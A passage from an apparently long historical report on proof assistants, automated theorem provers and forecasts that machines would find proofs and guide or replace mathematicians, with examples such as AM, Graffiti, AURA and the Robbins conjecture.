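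For a long time these systems could do very little mathematics. Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, recalls that in 1985 his version of LCF had no decimal notation, so users could not even write 2 + 2 = 4, and that other computer scientists regarded the field as "a joke". The push towards real numbers came from industry. In 1994 a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium chip led to a recall that cost Intel nearly half a billion dollars. John Harrison, a student of Gordon's, then built up a large part of real analysis in HOL to verify such arithmetic. McCarthy's engineering applications thus motivated some of the mathematics.

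### One system for all of mathematics

By the early 1990s there were many proof assistants, but hardly any could use another's proofs. An anonymous group, with the computer scientist Robert Boyer as main author, responded with *The QED Manifesto* (1994). The group wanted a single public system containing all important mathematical knowledge, with every proof checked by machine. The system was meant to help engineers and students, catch errors in published papers, and stand as a cultural monument comparable to the pyramids.

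Boyer and his colleagues thought this system would be useful mainly for writing up finished proofs and "perhaps possibly never" for discovering deep new ideas. Some of them complained that artificial intelligence had drawn away people who could have been checking proofs.

They were more optimistic about the labour. They estimated that an expert could formalise advanced undergraduate mathematics in at most ten times the time it takes to write a textbook proof, and often much less. They thought one mathematician in a thousand would probably be enough to build the library. About thirty researchers discussed the plan at a workshop near Chicago, and according to the report from Argonne National Laboratory, almost all of them agreed that it was worth pursuing. The participants also asked how to get mathematicians interested.

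In *The Politics of Representation*, the historian Stephanie Dick reads the manifesto as a political document. The manifesto expresses the hope that QED would be an antidote to "cultural relativism and nihilism", and it describes a plan to base everything on one "root logic". Dick argues that such a system would create the universality it claimed to express, because anything that did not fit would fall outside mathematics.

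She contrasts QED with MACSYMA, a computer algebra system that a group at MIT developed from the 1960s to the early 1980s. MACSYMA factored expressions and solved integrals but did not produce formal proofs. Joel Moses, one of its main developers, classified such systems as "radical", "liberal" or "conservative" by how much freedom they gave the user in writing a formula. He called MACSYMA "catholic" because it combined several approaches. Each module had its own methods, and users had to find a path through the modules by experience and trial and error. Moses distrusted top-down control in software and considered it a peculiarly American habit.

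His colleagues William Martin and Richard Fateman had larger hopes. In 1971 they imagined a system that would be the mathematician's "servant, co-worker, and occasionally, mentor", in a passage quoted in Neumaier's *Quotes on formalized mathematics and automatic mathematical assistants*. They guessed that a mathematician knows about 10,000 facts, roughly what a student would learn in four years at four facts an hour.

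Dick's contrast makes QED look more rigid than the manifesto intended. The manifesto called for a weak, uncontroversial root logic so that people could check proofs from many rival logics on top of it, and it warned against searching for one ideal logic. Dick's other main point is stronger. Both projects aimed to put mathematicians' knowledge into a form that people could use without understanding it. MACSYMA's users could apply techniques they had never learned, and the manifesto promised that researchers could build on results without "minute comprehension of the details". Both systems let people direct the work while reducing what they needed to understand.

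### Why most mathematicians stayed away

The QED project produced two workshops and a mailing list, but no system. Neumaier (2009), in *The QED Manifesto today*, called the project "dead for over a decade". Jones (2009), in a reply with the same title on the same mailing list, said he had always thought that inventing new languages would distract from improving the existing tools. In their 2016 *Preface* to an anniversary journal issue, Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk conceded that the project had in the obvious sense not succeeded at all, and that the division into incompatible systems had if anything got worse. But they credited it with bringing separate research groups together.

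Supporters of formalisation had trouble explaining what a mathematician would gain from it. Freek Wiedijk, in *The QED manifesto revisited* (2007), thought the main problem was that very few people worked on formalisation, partly because it had no "killer application". Formalising a proof took a great deal of work and produced files with no further use, about a theorem that people already understood and believed. Wiedijk also blamed formal proofs for looking like program code. He wanted systems that used ordinary logic and a declarative style. But Georges Gonthier, who had formalised the four-colour theorem, told him that the procedural style was far more efficient.

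The systems also had trouble with ordinary mathematics. Wiedijk chose four statements, from calculus, algebra, category theory and set theory, that most mathematicians would find unproblematic. None of the leading systems could express all four well. Nested sums and integrals were clumsy to write in Mizar, and the HOL family had no natural way to say "for all fields". A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

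Anyone who got past these difficulties still lacked a standard library. In an earlier paper, *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, Wiedijk put the work of building one at about 140 person-years, not counting the software. No small group could do that alone, but the libraries with many contributors were badly organised.

Practitioners were still making similar complaints around 2016 in *Automating Proofs*, an article in Communications of the ACM. Jeremy Avigad described a steep learning curve, after which a mathematician could prove "really quite trivial formal theorems". Tobias Nipkow, one of Isabelle's developers, said that users often had to formalise a lot of background material before reaching the theorem they cared about. McCarthy had expected machine-checked proofs to be shorter than conventional ones, but in practice they were longer. According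 to Jacques Carette, a computer scientist in Canada, universities also hardly recognised software development as work unless it led to a paper.

These obstacles reinforced one another. Mathematicians would not come without a library, and the library needed mathematicians to write it.

### How Lean and Mathlib drew mathematicians in

Some mathematicians had their own reasons to want a checker. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, began using proof assistants after an error was discovered in one of his old papers. In *What is the point of formalising mathematics?*, Paulson (2022) recalls that Voevodsky lectured frequently on the risk of such errors until his death in 2017, and that his standing gave the argument weight. His lectures did not, however, give other mathematicians a library to work with.

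Lean users started Mathlib in 2017, which gave them one shared library to build. Paulson attributes the change in mathematicians' attitudes to Buzzard's tireless promotion of Lean, and writes that Buzzard "recruited a veritable army". Paulson's own team was formalising advanced mathematics in Isabelle at the same time.

Wiedijk proposed undergraduate mathematics as a first goal for a library with many authors, and wrote that he would believe in a "Wikipedia for formalized mathematics" when he saw it happening. Buzzard (2020) quoted this in *QED manifesto revisited*, a post on the Lean community's chat server, and wondered whether Wiedijk could see it happening now. Wiedijk had asked how much of the first two years of Buzzard's university course was still missing from Lean, and Chris Hughes, one of the contributors, could give him a very complete answer. The big remaining gap was complex analysis.

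Lean did not meet all of Wiedijk's conditions. Mathlib uses ordinary logic, and Lean's type theory can easily express "for all fields", but most of Mathlib's proofs are lists of tactics that look like program code. Mathematicians adopted Lean anyway, which suggests that the look of the proofs had deterred them less than the lack of colleagues and a common library. Mathlib is also not the system that Boyer's group wanted, because it belongs to one proof assistant and the others have kept their own libraries.

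In 2022 Lean users finished checking a recent and difficult proof. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, had challenged them to check it because he was unsure of it. Avigad calls Scholze's public reaction to their progress a major event for the field. The same year Thomas Bloom and Bhavik Mehta used Lean to check Bloom's solution to a problem posed by Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham while the paper was still under review. In both cases people had found the proof before anyone typed it into Lean.

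## Who predicted that machines would take the lead, and who disagreed?

A few prominent mathematicians expected computers to find proofs as well as check them, and some thought computers would eventually do all of mathematics. The details of the best-known forecast of the 1970s are hard to establish because they come from other people's memories.

### Cohen's prediction

Reuben Hersh, a mathematician and philosopher of mathematics, recalled in 2016 that Paul Cohen had "enraged" him forty years earlier by predicting that computers would replace mathematicians. Cohen won a Fields Medal for his work on the continuum hypothesis, a question about the sizes of infinite sets. He showed in 1963 that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle it. Harris (2021) uses Hersh's sentence as an epigraph in *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*

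When Hersh recounted Cohen's prediction, he added in brackets that it would come true "at some unspecified future time". Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?* includes those words in the prediction that Cohen "reportedly" made, but they look like Hersh's own aside. Cohen may not have given a date, or Hersh may have forgotten it.

Math Scholar's *Computer theorem prover verifies sophisticated new result* (2021) gives a second account. The writer remembers a conversation in 1983 in which Cohen was convinced that the future of mathematics, "and much more", lay in artificial intelligence. This makes Hersh's story more believable, but the writer relies on Hersh for the claim about replacement. Neither man reports how Cohen thought machines would do it.

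### Zeilberger's theorems with a price

Doron Zeilberger, then at Temple University in Philadelphia, put his forecast in print. Zeilberger (1993), in *Theorems for a Price*, starts from a method that he and Herbert Wilf had developed for proving identities about sums. A simple example is C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n) = 2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Dividing by 2ⁿ turns this into the claim that the terms F(n, k) = C(n, k)/2ⁿ add up to 1 for every n. The computer then looks for a second expression G that satisfies

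```text
F(n+1, k) − F(n, k)  =  G(n, k+1) − G(n, k)
```

In this case G(n, k) = −C(n, k−1)/2ⁿ⁺¹ works. When we add up the equation over all k, the terms on the right cancel in pairs and leave zero. The sum for n + 1 is therefore the same as the sum for n, and since it is 1 for n = 0, it is always 1. To check the proof, a reader only has to check one equation between fractions.

For harder identities, finding G means solving an often huge system of linear equations with letters such as n among the coefficients. The system is much quicker to solve with numbers in place of the letters. A random system with more equations than unknowns is unlikely to have a solution, so if this one has a solution for several choices of numbers, the identity is very probably true. Zeilberger thought that paying for complete certainty would then be a waste of money, unless the identity was known to imply something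 like the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the prime numbers.

Zeilberger expected other parts of mathematics to go the same way. He imagined a paper from about 2100 whose abstract gives the Goldbach conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) a probability above 0.99999 of being true and puts the cost of certainty at $10 billion. Authors could rely on such a theorem if they stated its price, and a result deduced from two priced theorems would cost the sum of their prices. Eventually mathematicians would stop keeping track of prices and accept mathematics without rigorous proof. Human and machine mathematicians would work side by side, some developing concepts and others experimenting, and both would win Fields Medals. Zeilberger's own computer already had publications under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad.

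Zeilberger's argument is weakest where it moves from identities to other subjects. Testing an identity with a few numbers is convincing because the theory guarantees that a true identity has a proof of a known form. Zeilberger had no comparable theory for the Goldbach conjecture, and he called the extension speculation. George Andrews, who had just published a proof with Zeilberger and Ekhad, replied in 1994 with *The death of proof? Semi-rigorous mathematics? you've got to be kidding!* The two men stayed on good terms, and in *Curing the Andrews syndrom* Zeilberger lists the rebuttal among the references and thanks Andrews for stimulating discussions.

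Zeilberger went further in *WZ Theory, Chapter II* (1998), predicting that computers would become self-sufficient and do all the "serious" mathematics, while people would carry on with it as a sport. *The Method(!) of "Guess and Check"* (2015), which he co-wrote, predicted that mathematicians would be able to give up fully rigorous proofs in every subject within fifty years at most. It gave as the reason that such proofs are possible only for "relatively trivial statements", among which it counted Fermat's Last Theorem.

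### Gowers and the year 2099

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, published the most detailed forecast. His paper "Rough Structure and Classification" appeared in 2000 in the proceedings of a Tel Aviv conference on the mathematics of the coming century. Kontorovich (2025) recounts in *The Shape of Math To Come* that one section, titled "Will Mathematics Exist in 2099?", contains a dialogue between a mathematician and a computer, set two to three decades in the future.

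In Gowers's dialogue, a mathematician asks whether a set containing some fixed fraction of the numbers from 1 to N must contain three equally spaced numbers if N is large enough. The computer answers yes, since the spacing could be zero. After the mathematician rules that out, the computer suggests a proof by induction, which doesn't help, and then supplies examples on request. Gowers wanted the computer to be "very helpful to the mathematician, while not doing anything particularly clever". Its role is to assist, since the mathematician asks the question and decides which suggestions are worth following.

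This was the first of three stages that Gowers expected within the century. As the machines improved, there would be a "golden age" in which computers were good research assistants but people still contributed the deep insights. By the end, mathematicians would only have to learn how to use theorem-proving machines and find interesting applications for them, a skill that "would hardly be pure mathematics as we know it today". People would still choose what to ask, so the machines would guide them rather than replace them entirely.

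His later forecasts leave people less to do. At a panel discussion described in *The future of proof* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2015), he said there was a good chance that computers would displace human mathematicians by the end of the century. He added that computers good enough to prove results would also become good at deciding which results to prove. In the abstract of his talk *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (2017), he predicted that computers would probably surpass people at finding proofs "within a small number of decades".

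Gowers was confident because people do find proofs, and it might be possible to analyse how they do it. At the panel he asked his audience to imagine a diligent student who is not especially bright. An experienced teacher can often see how such a student would arrive at a proof, and might be able to describe the method precisely enough for a machine to follow. Gowers therefore favoured programs that imitate people over those that rely on speed and memory. In *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, a lecture for Microsoft, he called progress so far disappointing because the best programs failed on many problems that an averagely good undergraduate could solve.

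In April 2022 Timothy Gowers announced a team to build a prover based on written rules for how people find proofs. Azerbayev (2022), in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, responded the same day that the study of human proof-finding would be fruitful but the prover would almost certainly fail. Researchers had tried to write down rules for vision, speech and board games, and each new rule had exposed more cases that the rules did not cover. Programs that learned their own methods had succeeded instead. Azerbayev suspected that finding proofs also depends on a method too complicated for people to discover and write out. If the method were simple enough, teachers would already teach it, but students still learn mostly by doing exercises.

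Azerbayev was right about the method. In his 2026 blog post *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers writes that he had hoped to extend the range of problems a computer could solve, but that "that ship has sailed". The speed of language models had surprised him. He now thinks machines will at some point be better than people at all aspects of solving problems, and perhaps also at posing them and building theories. He thinks this might happen within two or three years, though he does not rule out a longer period of interesting work with AI. Zeilberger predicted that rigorous proof would matter less, but Gowers expects it to matter even more in an age of AI, because errors would otherwise multiply.

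### Nearer deadlines

Other forecasters thought machines would take the lead in much less than a century. *Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* (2021) reports that Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, expected computers to beat people at finding and proving new theorems by 2030.

Buzzard disagreed. In *What is the point of computers?* (2021) he promised to eat his hat if, within ten years, a computer "all by itself" proved the Riemann hypothesis or any other open problem of interest to mainstream pure mathematicians. He expected tools that help people, such as databases in which doctoral students could search for theorems and counterexamples. Alan Bundy, a specialist in automated proof at Edinburgh, had similarly argued in 2011 for provers as practical tools for working mathematicians. Buzzard's prediction now looks wrong, because by 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the unit-distance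 problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Gowers thinks no human should get credit for the solution.

In *Will computers prove theorems?*, written after ChatGPT arrived, Buzzard still guessed that no machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis at the press of a button within ten years. But he thought it "not out of the question" that machines would by then be giving people mathematical ideas. This is one of the few forecasts that directly describe machines guiding mathematicians.

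The research organisation Epoch AI interviewed three Fields medallists, Gowers, Terence Tao and Richard Borcherds, as well as Evan Chen, an expert on olympiad problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system had recently come close to the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. All four agreed that machines could in principle do mathematical research without people. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people "in about ten years or so", after a short period of working together, and that human intervention would then only make the results worse. He recalled strong chess players telling him that computers would soon reach a limit because they did not understand the game.

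Tao was more cautious. He thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years, and wanted people and machines to gain a good deal of experience working together first. One reason was that mathematicians publish only their best proofs, so models are trained on few failed attempts and do not learn how to change course after one. Another was that a research area may have only a dozen relevant papers to learn from. He still thought full automation might be possible within a decade if somebody paid for a "Manhattan project", far sooner than the date Gowers had given in 2015. He was more confident that within about five years he would explain a proof to an assistant that helped to formalise it.

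Chen expected language models to be very good at generating conjectures because they can search the literature of many fields at once. He said that people go to conferences and hope that something they hear happens to match their own work.

The table sorts these forecasts by what the machine would do. A dash means no fixed date.

| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
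| c. 1976 | Cohen, according to Hersh | Computers replace mathematicians | – | replace |
| 1993 | Zeilberger | Machine mathematicians develop concepts alongside people, and theorems carry prices | c. 2100 for the Goldbach example | guide |
| 1998 | Zeilberger | Computers do all "serious" mathematics | – | replace |
| 2000 | Gowers, first stage | A computer helps in conversation without being clever | 2020–2030 | assist |
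| 2000 | Gowers, last stage | Machines find the proofs and people apply them | 2100 | guide |
| 2011 | Bundy | Provers become practical tools | – | assist |
| 2015 | Gowers | Machines prove theorems and choose which to prove | 2100 | replace |
| 2017 | Gowers | Computers surpass people at finding proofs | a few decades | guide |
| by 2021 | Szegedy | Computers beat people at finding and proving theorems | 2030 | guide |
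| 2021 | Buzzard | Tools help, but computers alone solve no open problem of wide interest | 2031 | assist |
| after ChatGPT | Buzzard | Machines may give people ideas | ten years | guide |
| 2024–25 | Tao | AI helps to formalise a proof that a person explains | about five years | assist |
| 2024–25 | Chen | Language models generate conjectures | – | guide |
| 2024–25 | Borcherds | AI overtakes people at research | about ten years | replace |

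### What would it mean to beat a mathematician?

Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, objects to the words "beat" and "replace". A chess program beats a person because both are trying to win the same game, and Harris asks what the corresponding contest in mathematics would be. Philosophers' lists of the purposes of proofs include checking validity, which is usually routine for most mathematicians, but also convincing other people, explaining why a theorem is true, introducing new techniques and organising results into a theory.

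Harris himself thinks that mathematics turns rigorous proofs into heuristics, which people then use to find further proofs. He illustrates this with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Ten experts asked to write out the proof as a series of logical steps would produce ten different versions, each leaving out some details, and all ten would call their version Wiles's proof. Harris sees the published proof as the start of an open-ended conversation, to which a formal proof that a kernel accepts would add only one more version.

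If mathematics is valuable as something people do, having machines do it is like having them perform music. Harris asks who the audience would be. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in 2020 that by the time computers can replace people in all of mathematical research, they may also be able to replace musicians and science journalists. An essay in Boston Review describes mathematical research as a rare surviving example of "unalienated labor", work that people do because they enjoy it. AI researchers, by contrast, have treated mathematics since the 1950s as "a challenge and a trophy".

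Harris also asks who would make the decision. Mathematicians once had professional typists but now have to prepare their own manuscripts in the typesetting system LaTeX. As far as he can tell, publishers made that change and the leaders of the profession went along with it. Journals could start requiring machine-checked proofs in the same way. Referees might welcome the relief, but then nobody except the author would need to understand a paper.

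None of this shows that machines will fail to find proofs. Harris argues that finding them would not amount to replacing mathematicians, and his argument holds up even if Szegedy's forecast comes true. Gowers poses a stronger challenge to it by asking why a machine couldn't do the explaining too. He imagines a world in which machines have solved many problems and can explain each solution in as much detail as a reader wants. He would be sad to lose the pleasure of working on a problem for years, but he finds it hard to argue that everyone else should do without the results because a tiny part of the population enjoys finding them slowly.

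### Who pays for automation?

*Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor* (Ochigame, 2023) challenges three recurring assumptions about the subject. One is that machine-checked proofs make peer review and similar institutions unnecessary, but people still have to agree that the code states the intended theorem and that the theorem matters. Another is that mathematicians can formalise all of their knowledge, but much of it is unpublished folklore or skill acquired through practice, and some proofs that depend on diagrams are difficult to put into a formal language.

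The third assumption is that the needs of mathematicians drive the field. Ochigame points instead to its funders. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency saw formal verification as central to computer security, and the US Air Force still pays for work on theorem proving. Microsoft, Google and Meta have invested more recently, partly to show investors and the public what their AI can do. Google has advertised an effort to "create an automatic mathematician", and Meta has asked, "Is human led mathematics over?" Companies that sell AI have an interest in such predictions, which is a reason to discount their slogans. That reason applies less to Cohen, Zeilberger and Gowers, who were university mathematicians and made their forecasts before language models were a business.

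Ochigame expects automation to shift work rather than remove it. People would have to program the systems, prepare the data and explain the resulting proofs, while the current system of credit rewards whoever proves a theorem first. Wealthy institutions with more computing power would also gain an advantage. In 2023 Ochigame knew of no important theorem first proved by a highly automated search with little human guidance, but thought one might appear.

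Dean and Naibo (2024) raise a different objection, based on logic. In *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, they argue that the limits on what programs can compute, and how quickly, make finding proofs inherently difficult. In their view, the successes of automated provers and language models do not count against this, because such programs work by brute-force search and can therefore settle only statements of low logical complexity, roughly those with a simple pattern of "for all" and "there is".

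The mathematics behind the argument is sound, but it concerns methods that have to work for every statement. People face the same limits and still prove theorems, because they choose statements that are far from typical. Gowers based his programme on this fact. "Brute force" is also a poor description of some recent results. According to Gowers, the OpenAI model's solution to the unit-distance problem used some highly non-trivial mathematics that people had developed.

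### How common was the expectation?

Indirect evidence suggests that most mathematicians did not share these forecasts. Cohen's prediction made Hersh angry, and in 2021 Harris could say only that "more than one prominent mathematician" had publicly predicted that mathematicians would be replaced. In 2024 Buzzard said opinion was divided on whether machines would ever prove interesting deep conjectures by themselves, and called the idea science fiction for now. Most mathematicians had not adopted proof assistants even for checking proofs. The Epoch interviews show a different mood, but three Fields medallists and an olympiad expert, all willing to talk about AI, are not a typical sample.

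Even fewer people predicted that machines would guide mathematicians, rather than help or replace them. Buzzard's remark about ideas and Chen's about conjectures come closest. Other forecasts count as predictions of guidance only because they leave people something to do, and Gowers described the last of his three stages as the end of pure mathematics rather than a partnership. Hardly anyone expected proof assistants in particular to guide mathematicians, since designers such as Milner and de Bruijn meant people to direct the proof. The belief that mathematicians once expected this is mostly a later interpretation that combines predictions about automated provers, such as Simon and Newell's in 1958, with the history of programs designed for checking.

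People have also come to see Gowers's paper as more optimistic than its ending suggests. Kontorovich finds its imagined dialogue "eerily similar" to conversations with current chatbots, and *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* (2026), a study that relied heavily on language models and automated solvers, says that the golden age is now beginning. In Gowers's scenario, that age comes before one in which mathematicians only operate the machines.

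## Did any program before language models change where mathematicians looked?

In 1966, SAM V supplied the decisive step for one lemma, but the step mattered only because a mathematician happened to notice it on the screen. Over the next half century, a few other programs could more reasonably be said to have guided mathematicians, some by proposing conjectures and others by finding proofs that people had missed.

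### AM's rediscoveries

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM for the doctorate he finished at Stanford in 1976. It started with about 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb for forming new concepts and rating how interesting they were, but it had no theorem to prove. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had multiplication and divisors, that rule led it to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM then conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way, and it also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture.

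AM tested its conjectures on examples and proved none of them. Its valuable finds were already known. The most surprising were the numbers with more divisors than any smaller number (2, 4, 6, 12 and so on). Lenat had not heard of them, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915.

Critics disputed how much of this the program had done. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Ritchie and Hanna argued that Lenat's thesis described a simpler and more uniform program than the one he had run, and that some important steps seemed to depend on rules written just for those steps. The same year, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed much of AM's apparent taste to Lisp, the language in which it stored each concept as a short program. Lisp is so well suited to elementary mathematics that a small change to one meaningful definition often produces another,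 though this worked less often as the definitions grew longer.

AM selected its own questions, but no mathematician pursued any of them, so it did not guide anyone's research. Colton leaves AM out of his review, which covers only programs that added something to mathematics.

### Graffiti's conjectures

Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician in Houston, began work in the 1980s on Graffiti, a program that makes conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Mathematicians describe a graph with numbers called invariants, such as its radius or the number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. Graffiti looks for inequalities between sums of invariants that hold for every graph in its database.

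Most such inequalities are true but worthless. Graffiti therefore applied two filters before the slow test against the database. One, the "dalmatian" heuristic, kept a new bound only if it was sharper than every earlier bound for at least one stored graph. Fajtlowicz then set aside the conjectures he could easily prove and sent the rest to graph theorists.

An early conjecture from Graffiti was that the average distance between two points of a connected graph, counted in lines, is never greater than the independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. In a chain of three points, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the average is 4/3, and the independence number is 2 because the end points are not joined. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988. Some of Graffiti's other conjectures were false, including one that the number of colours plus the radius is at most the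 largest number of lines at any point plus the number of points with that many lines. A graph theorist found a counterexample to it, and another program, AutoGraphiX, helped to refute three more.

By Colton's count, mathematicians had published over 60 papers investigating Graffiti's conjectures by 2002. This makes Graffiti the clearest case of a program guiding mathematicians before language models, though its scope was narrow. Fajtlowicz chose the subject, the invariants and the form of the conjectures, and Graffiti had no part in the proofs.

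Colton's own program, NumbersWithNames, looked for relations between well-known sequences of whole numbers. It found that perfect numbers (those equal to the sum of their smaller divisors) have a prime number of 1s when written in binary. The first three are 6, 28 and 496, or 110, 11100 and 111110000. Colton proved the result, and the proof is short for even perfect numbers, the only kind anyone has found. Each has the form 2ⁿ(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1), where the second factor is prime, so in binary it is n + 1 ones followed by n zeros. The number of ones must be prime because 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 can be prime only if n + 1 is. The result is pretty but has no particular use, unlike Graffiti's bounds, which can save mathematicians the long calculation some invariants require.

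### AURA and the uses of failure

Larry Wos worked at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago from 1957 and took up theorem proving in 1963. He asked mathematicians how they found their proofs, but none could say precisely, according to *Top of his game* (The University of Chicago Magazine, 1997). Wos, a keen gambler, looked for strategies instead.

Wos's best-known strategy, the set of support, requires each deduction to use the negated theorem or something already derived from it, so a program cannot draw conclusions from the axioms alone. In the earlier proof that 3 divides 60, the program could still combine the general law about division with "3 does not divide 60", but it could no longer combine the law with itself to produce endless laws about longer chains. *Larry Wos* (Beeson, Bonacina and colleagues, 2022) explains that the axioms of a mathematical theory are normally consistent,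 so deductions from them alone will not reach the contradiction the program needs. Wos proved that resolution with this restriction can still find a proof whenever there is one.

In the 1970s and 1980s, Wos's group developed AURA, the Automated Reasoning Assistant. In *AfterMath*, Dick (2011) describes how the researchers and the program together contributed to pure mathematics "by very untraditional means", and argues that this changed the researchers' mathematical intuition. Winker and Wos (1978) show some of this change in *Automated Generation of Models and Counterexamples and Its Application to Open Questions*, which lists the computer runs behind one result, including those that led nowhere.

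Their subject was ternary Boolean algebra, a version of the algebra of logic in which an operation f combines three elements and an operation g acts on one. It has five axioms, and the open question was which of them were unnecessary. Axioms 4 and 5 follow from the others. To show that axiom 2, f(y, x, x) = x, does not follow from the other four, one needs a model, a small set with tables for f and g in which those four hold and axiom 2 fails.

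In the first run, the program derived axioms 4 and 5 and the equation g(g(x)) = x from axioms 1, 2 and 3. In the second run, it started from axioms 1, 3, 4 and 5 and derived neither axiom 2 nor that equation. Steve Winker and Wos took the missing equation as a hint and tried to build a model containing an element a for which g(g(a)) ≠ a.

For the third run, they added three extra equations to simplify the search. One turned out to imply g(g(x)) = x, so they dropped it. They then examined the proof of g(g(a)) = a from axioms 1, 2 and 3, found the term it depended on, and gave that term a different value so that the proof would fail. Two more runs used incomplete tables, and the seventh confirmed a model with three elements a, b and c, where g(a) = b, g(b) = c and g(c) = b. Here g(g(a)) is c, and f(a, c, c) is a instead of c, which violates axiom 2.

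A program's failure to find a proof shows very little, since the program may just have run out of time. Winker and Wos still learned to use such failures as evidence of where a counterexample might be, and to look for the place where they could break a proof. This changed how they looked for mathematics. But the provers mostly changed the intuition of the people who built and ran them, and the abstract algebra those people worked on suited the program.

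Winker, Wos and Lusk (1981) used the same approach in *Semigroups, antiautomorphisms, and involutions* to answer a question from the algebraist Irving Kaplansky about semigroups, which are sets with a multiplication in which brackets don't matter. An antiautomorphism rearranges the elements so that every product comes out in reverse order, and it is an involution if doing it twice puts everything back. Kaplansky asked whether a finite semigroup can have an antiautomorphism but no involution. The researchers found that it can. The smallest examples have seven elements, and there are exactly four of them. They write that the program "did not calculate the solution directly" but helped them to generate and examine models. AURA assisted in a search that the researchers directed, on a question that Kaplansky chose.

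Dick has also described how researchers in the field imagined the computer. Some saw it as a "slave" for tedious work, others as a "mentor" that could give mathematicians direction. AURA's name, short for Automated Reasoning Assistant, put it between the two. Ochigame concludes more broadly from Dick's study that automated proving has always needed moments of human insight, which blurs the line between automated and interactive provers.

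### The Robbins conjecture

Herbert Robbins posed his problem at Harvard in the 1930s. It is about three equations, given here as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning*:

```text
x + y = y + x
(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
−(−(x + y) + −(x + −y)) = x
```

If + means "or" and − means "not", all three are true. The third then means that "x or y" and "x or not y" are both true exactly when x is. Robbins asked whether any operations + and − on any set that obey these equations must also obey all the other laws of Boolean algebra, such as −−x = x. Edward Huntington had shown in 1933 that they must if the third equation is replaced by a slightly longer one. The logician Alfred Tarski worked on Robbins's version and gave it to his students at Berkeley, but none of them solved it.

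Winker brought the problem to Wos in 1979. Wos suggested adding extra assumptions until the conjecture became provable, and Winker wondered what use that would be. According to The University of Chicago Magazine, Wos admitted that a mathematician would learn nothing from it but thought a gambler would learn a lot, because if many weak assumptions were each enough to prove the conjecture, it was probably true.

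Winker found, partly by computer and partly by ordinary mathematics, two especially simple conditions that each make an algebra obeying Robbins's equations Boolean. The first is that it contains elements c and d with c + d = c. The second is the weaker condition that it contains c and d with −(c + d) = −c. In a Boolean algebra, "false" can serve as d, because "c or false" is the same as c, but Robbins's equations do not obviously provide such an element.

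William McCune, a colleague of Wos's, returned to the problem in 1996 with a new program, EQP ("equational prover"). EQP derives new equations by substituting equals for equals, using unification to find where a substitution fits. The first two equations are built into its matching, so it treats sums that differ only in order or brackets as the same. A sum of six different terms has 30,240 such forms (720 orders times 42 bracketings), and a program without this feature would waste much of its time moving between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes much of EQP's success to this feature.

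EQP derived Winker's second condition from Robbins's equations after running for about eight days on an IBM RS/6000 processor and using about 30 megabytes of memory. Together with Winker's earlier result, this proved the conjecture. The proof had 15 steps, so the effort had gone into finding them. McCune and several outside mathematicians checked it by hand. Marciszewski (1997), in *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*, dates the solution to October 1996.

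The New York Times put the result on its front page that December and commented that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". Robbins, then 81, was thrilled. Wos told The University of Chicago Magazine that other mathematicians had become defensive because they did not want to feel obsolete. He saw such programs as loyal assistants that would do the grunt work "and sometimes much more".

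A person chose this question, and Winker reduced it to one the machine could answer. EQP then found the rest of the proof, which good mathematicians had failed to find for some sixty years. By this report's standard that is guidance, but on a single problem. The proof settled the question but didn't open a new area, and its steps explained little. Bernd Dahn published a revised version for human readers in 1998. Wos used another Argonne prover, Otter, to find shorter proofs, but Beeson and colleagues write that the individual formulas in these proofs were very large, and that it is hard to say whether such a proof is simpler.

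Ranganathan Padmanabhan, a mathematician who worked on lattices and geometry, relied on the Argonne provers for longer. He thought up all the conjectures himself and sent them to McCune, who adjusted Otter's settings, ran it and emailed back the proofs it found. This went on for about three years, and all the conjectures turned out to be true.

### Networks that predict one quantity from another

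Computers had influenced mathematicians' choice of questions more deeply through plain calculation. In the early 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used a computer to help them study examples of elliptic curves, a kind of cubic equation. They chose what to calculate and noticed a pattern in the results themselves, which led them to formulate what became one of the most famous conjectures in number theory.

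*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies et al., 2021) describes a way to use neural networks to help mathematicians notice relations. Researchers at DeepMind worked on it with the mathematicians András Juhász, Marc Lackenby and Geordie Williamson. The mathematician first suspects that two kinds of data about the same objects are related. A neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, then learns to predict one from the other. If it does much better than chance on new examples, there is probably a relation to find. A technique called attribution then measures how strongly the prediction changes when each input changes slightly, so the mathematician can see which inputs matter.

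They illustrate the method with solids that have flat faces. A network learns to predict the number of faces from the number of corners, the number of edges, the volume and the surface area. Attribution shows that only the corners and edges matter, and a person can then guess Euler's formula, faces = edges − corners + 2. A cube has 12 edges and 8 corners, so it has 6 faces.

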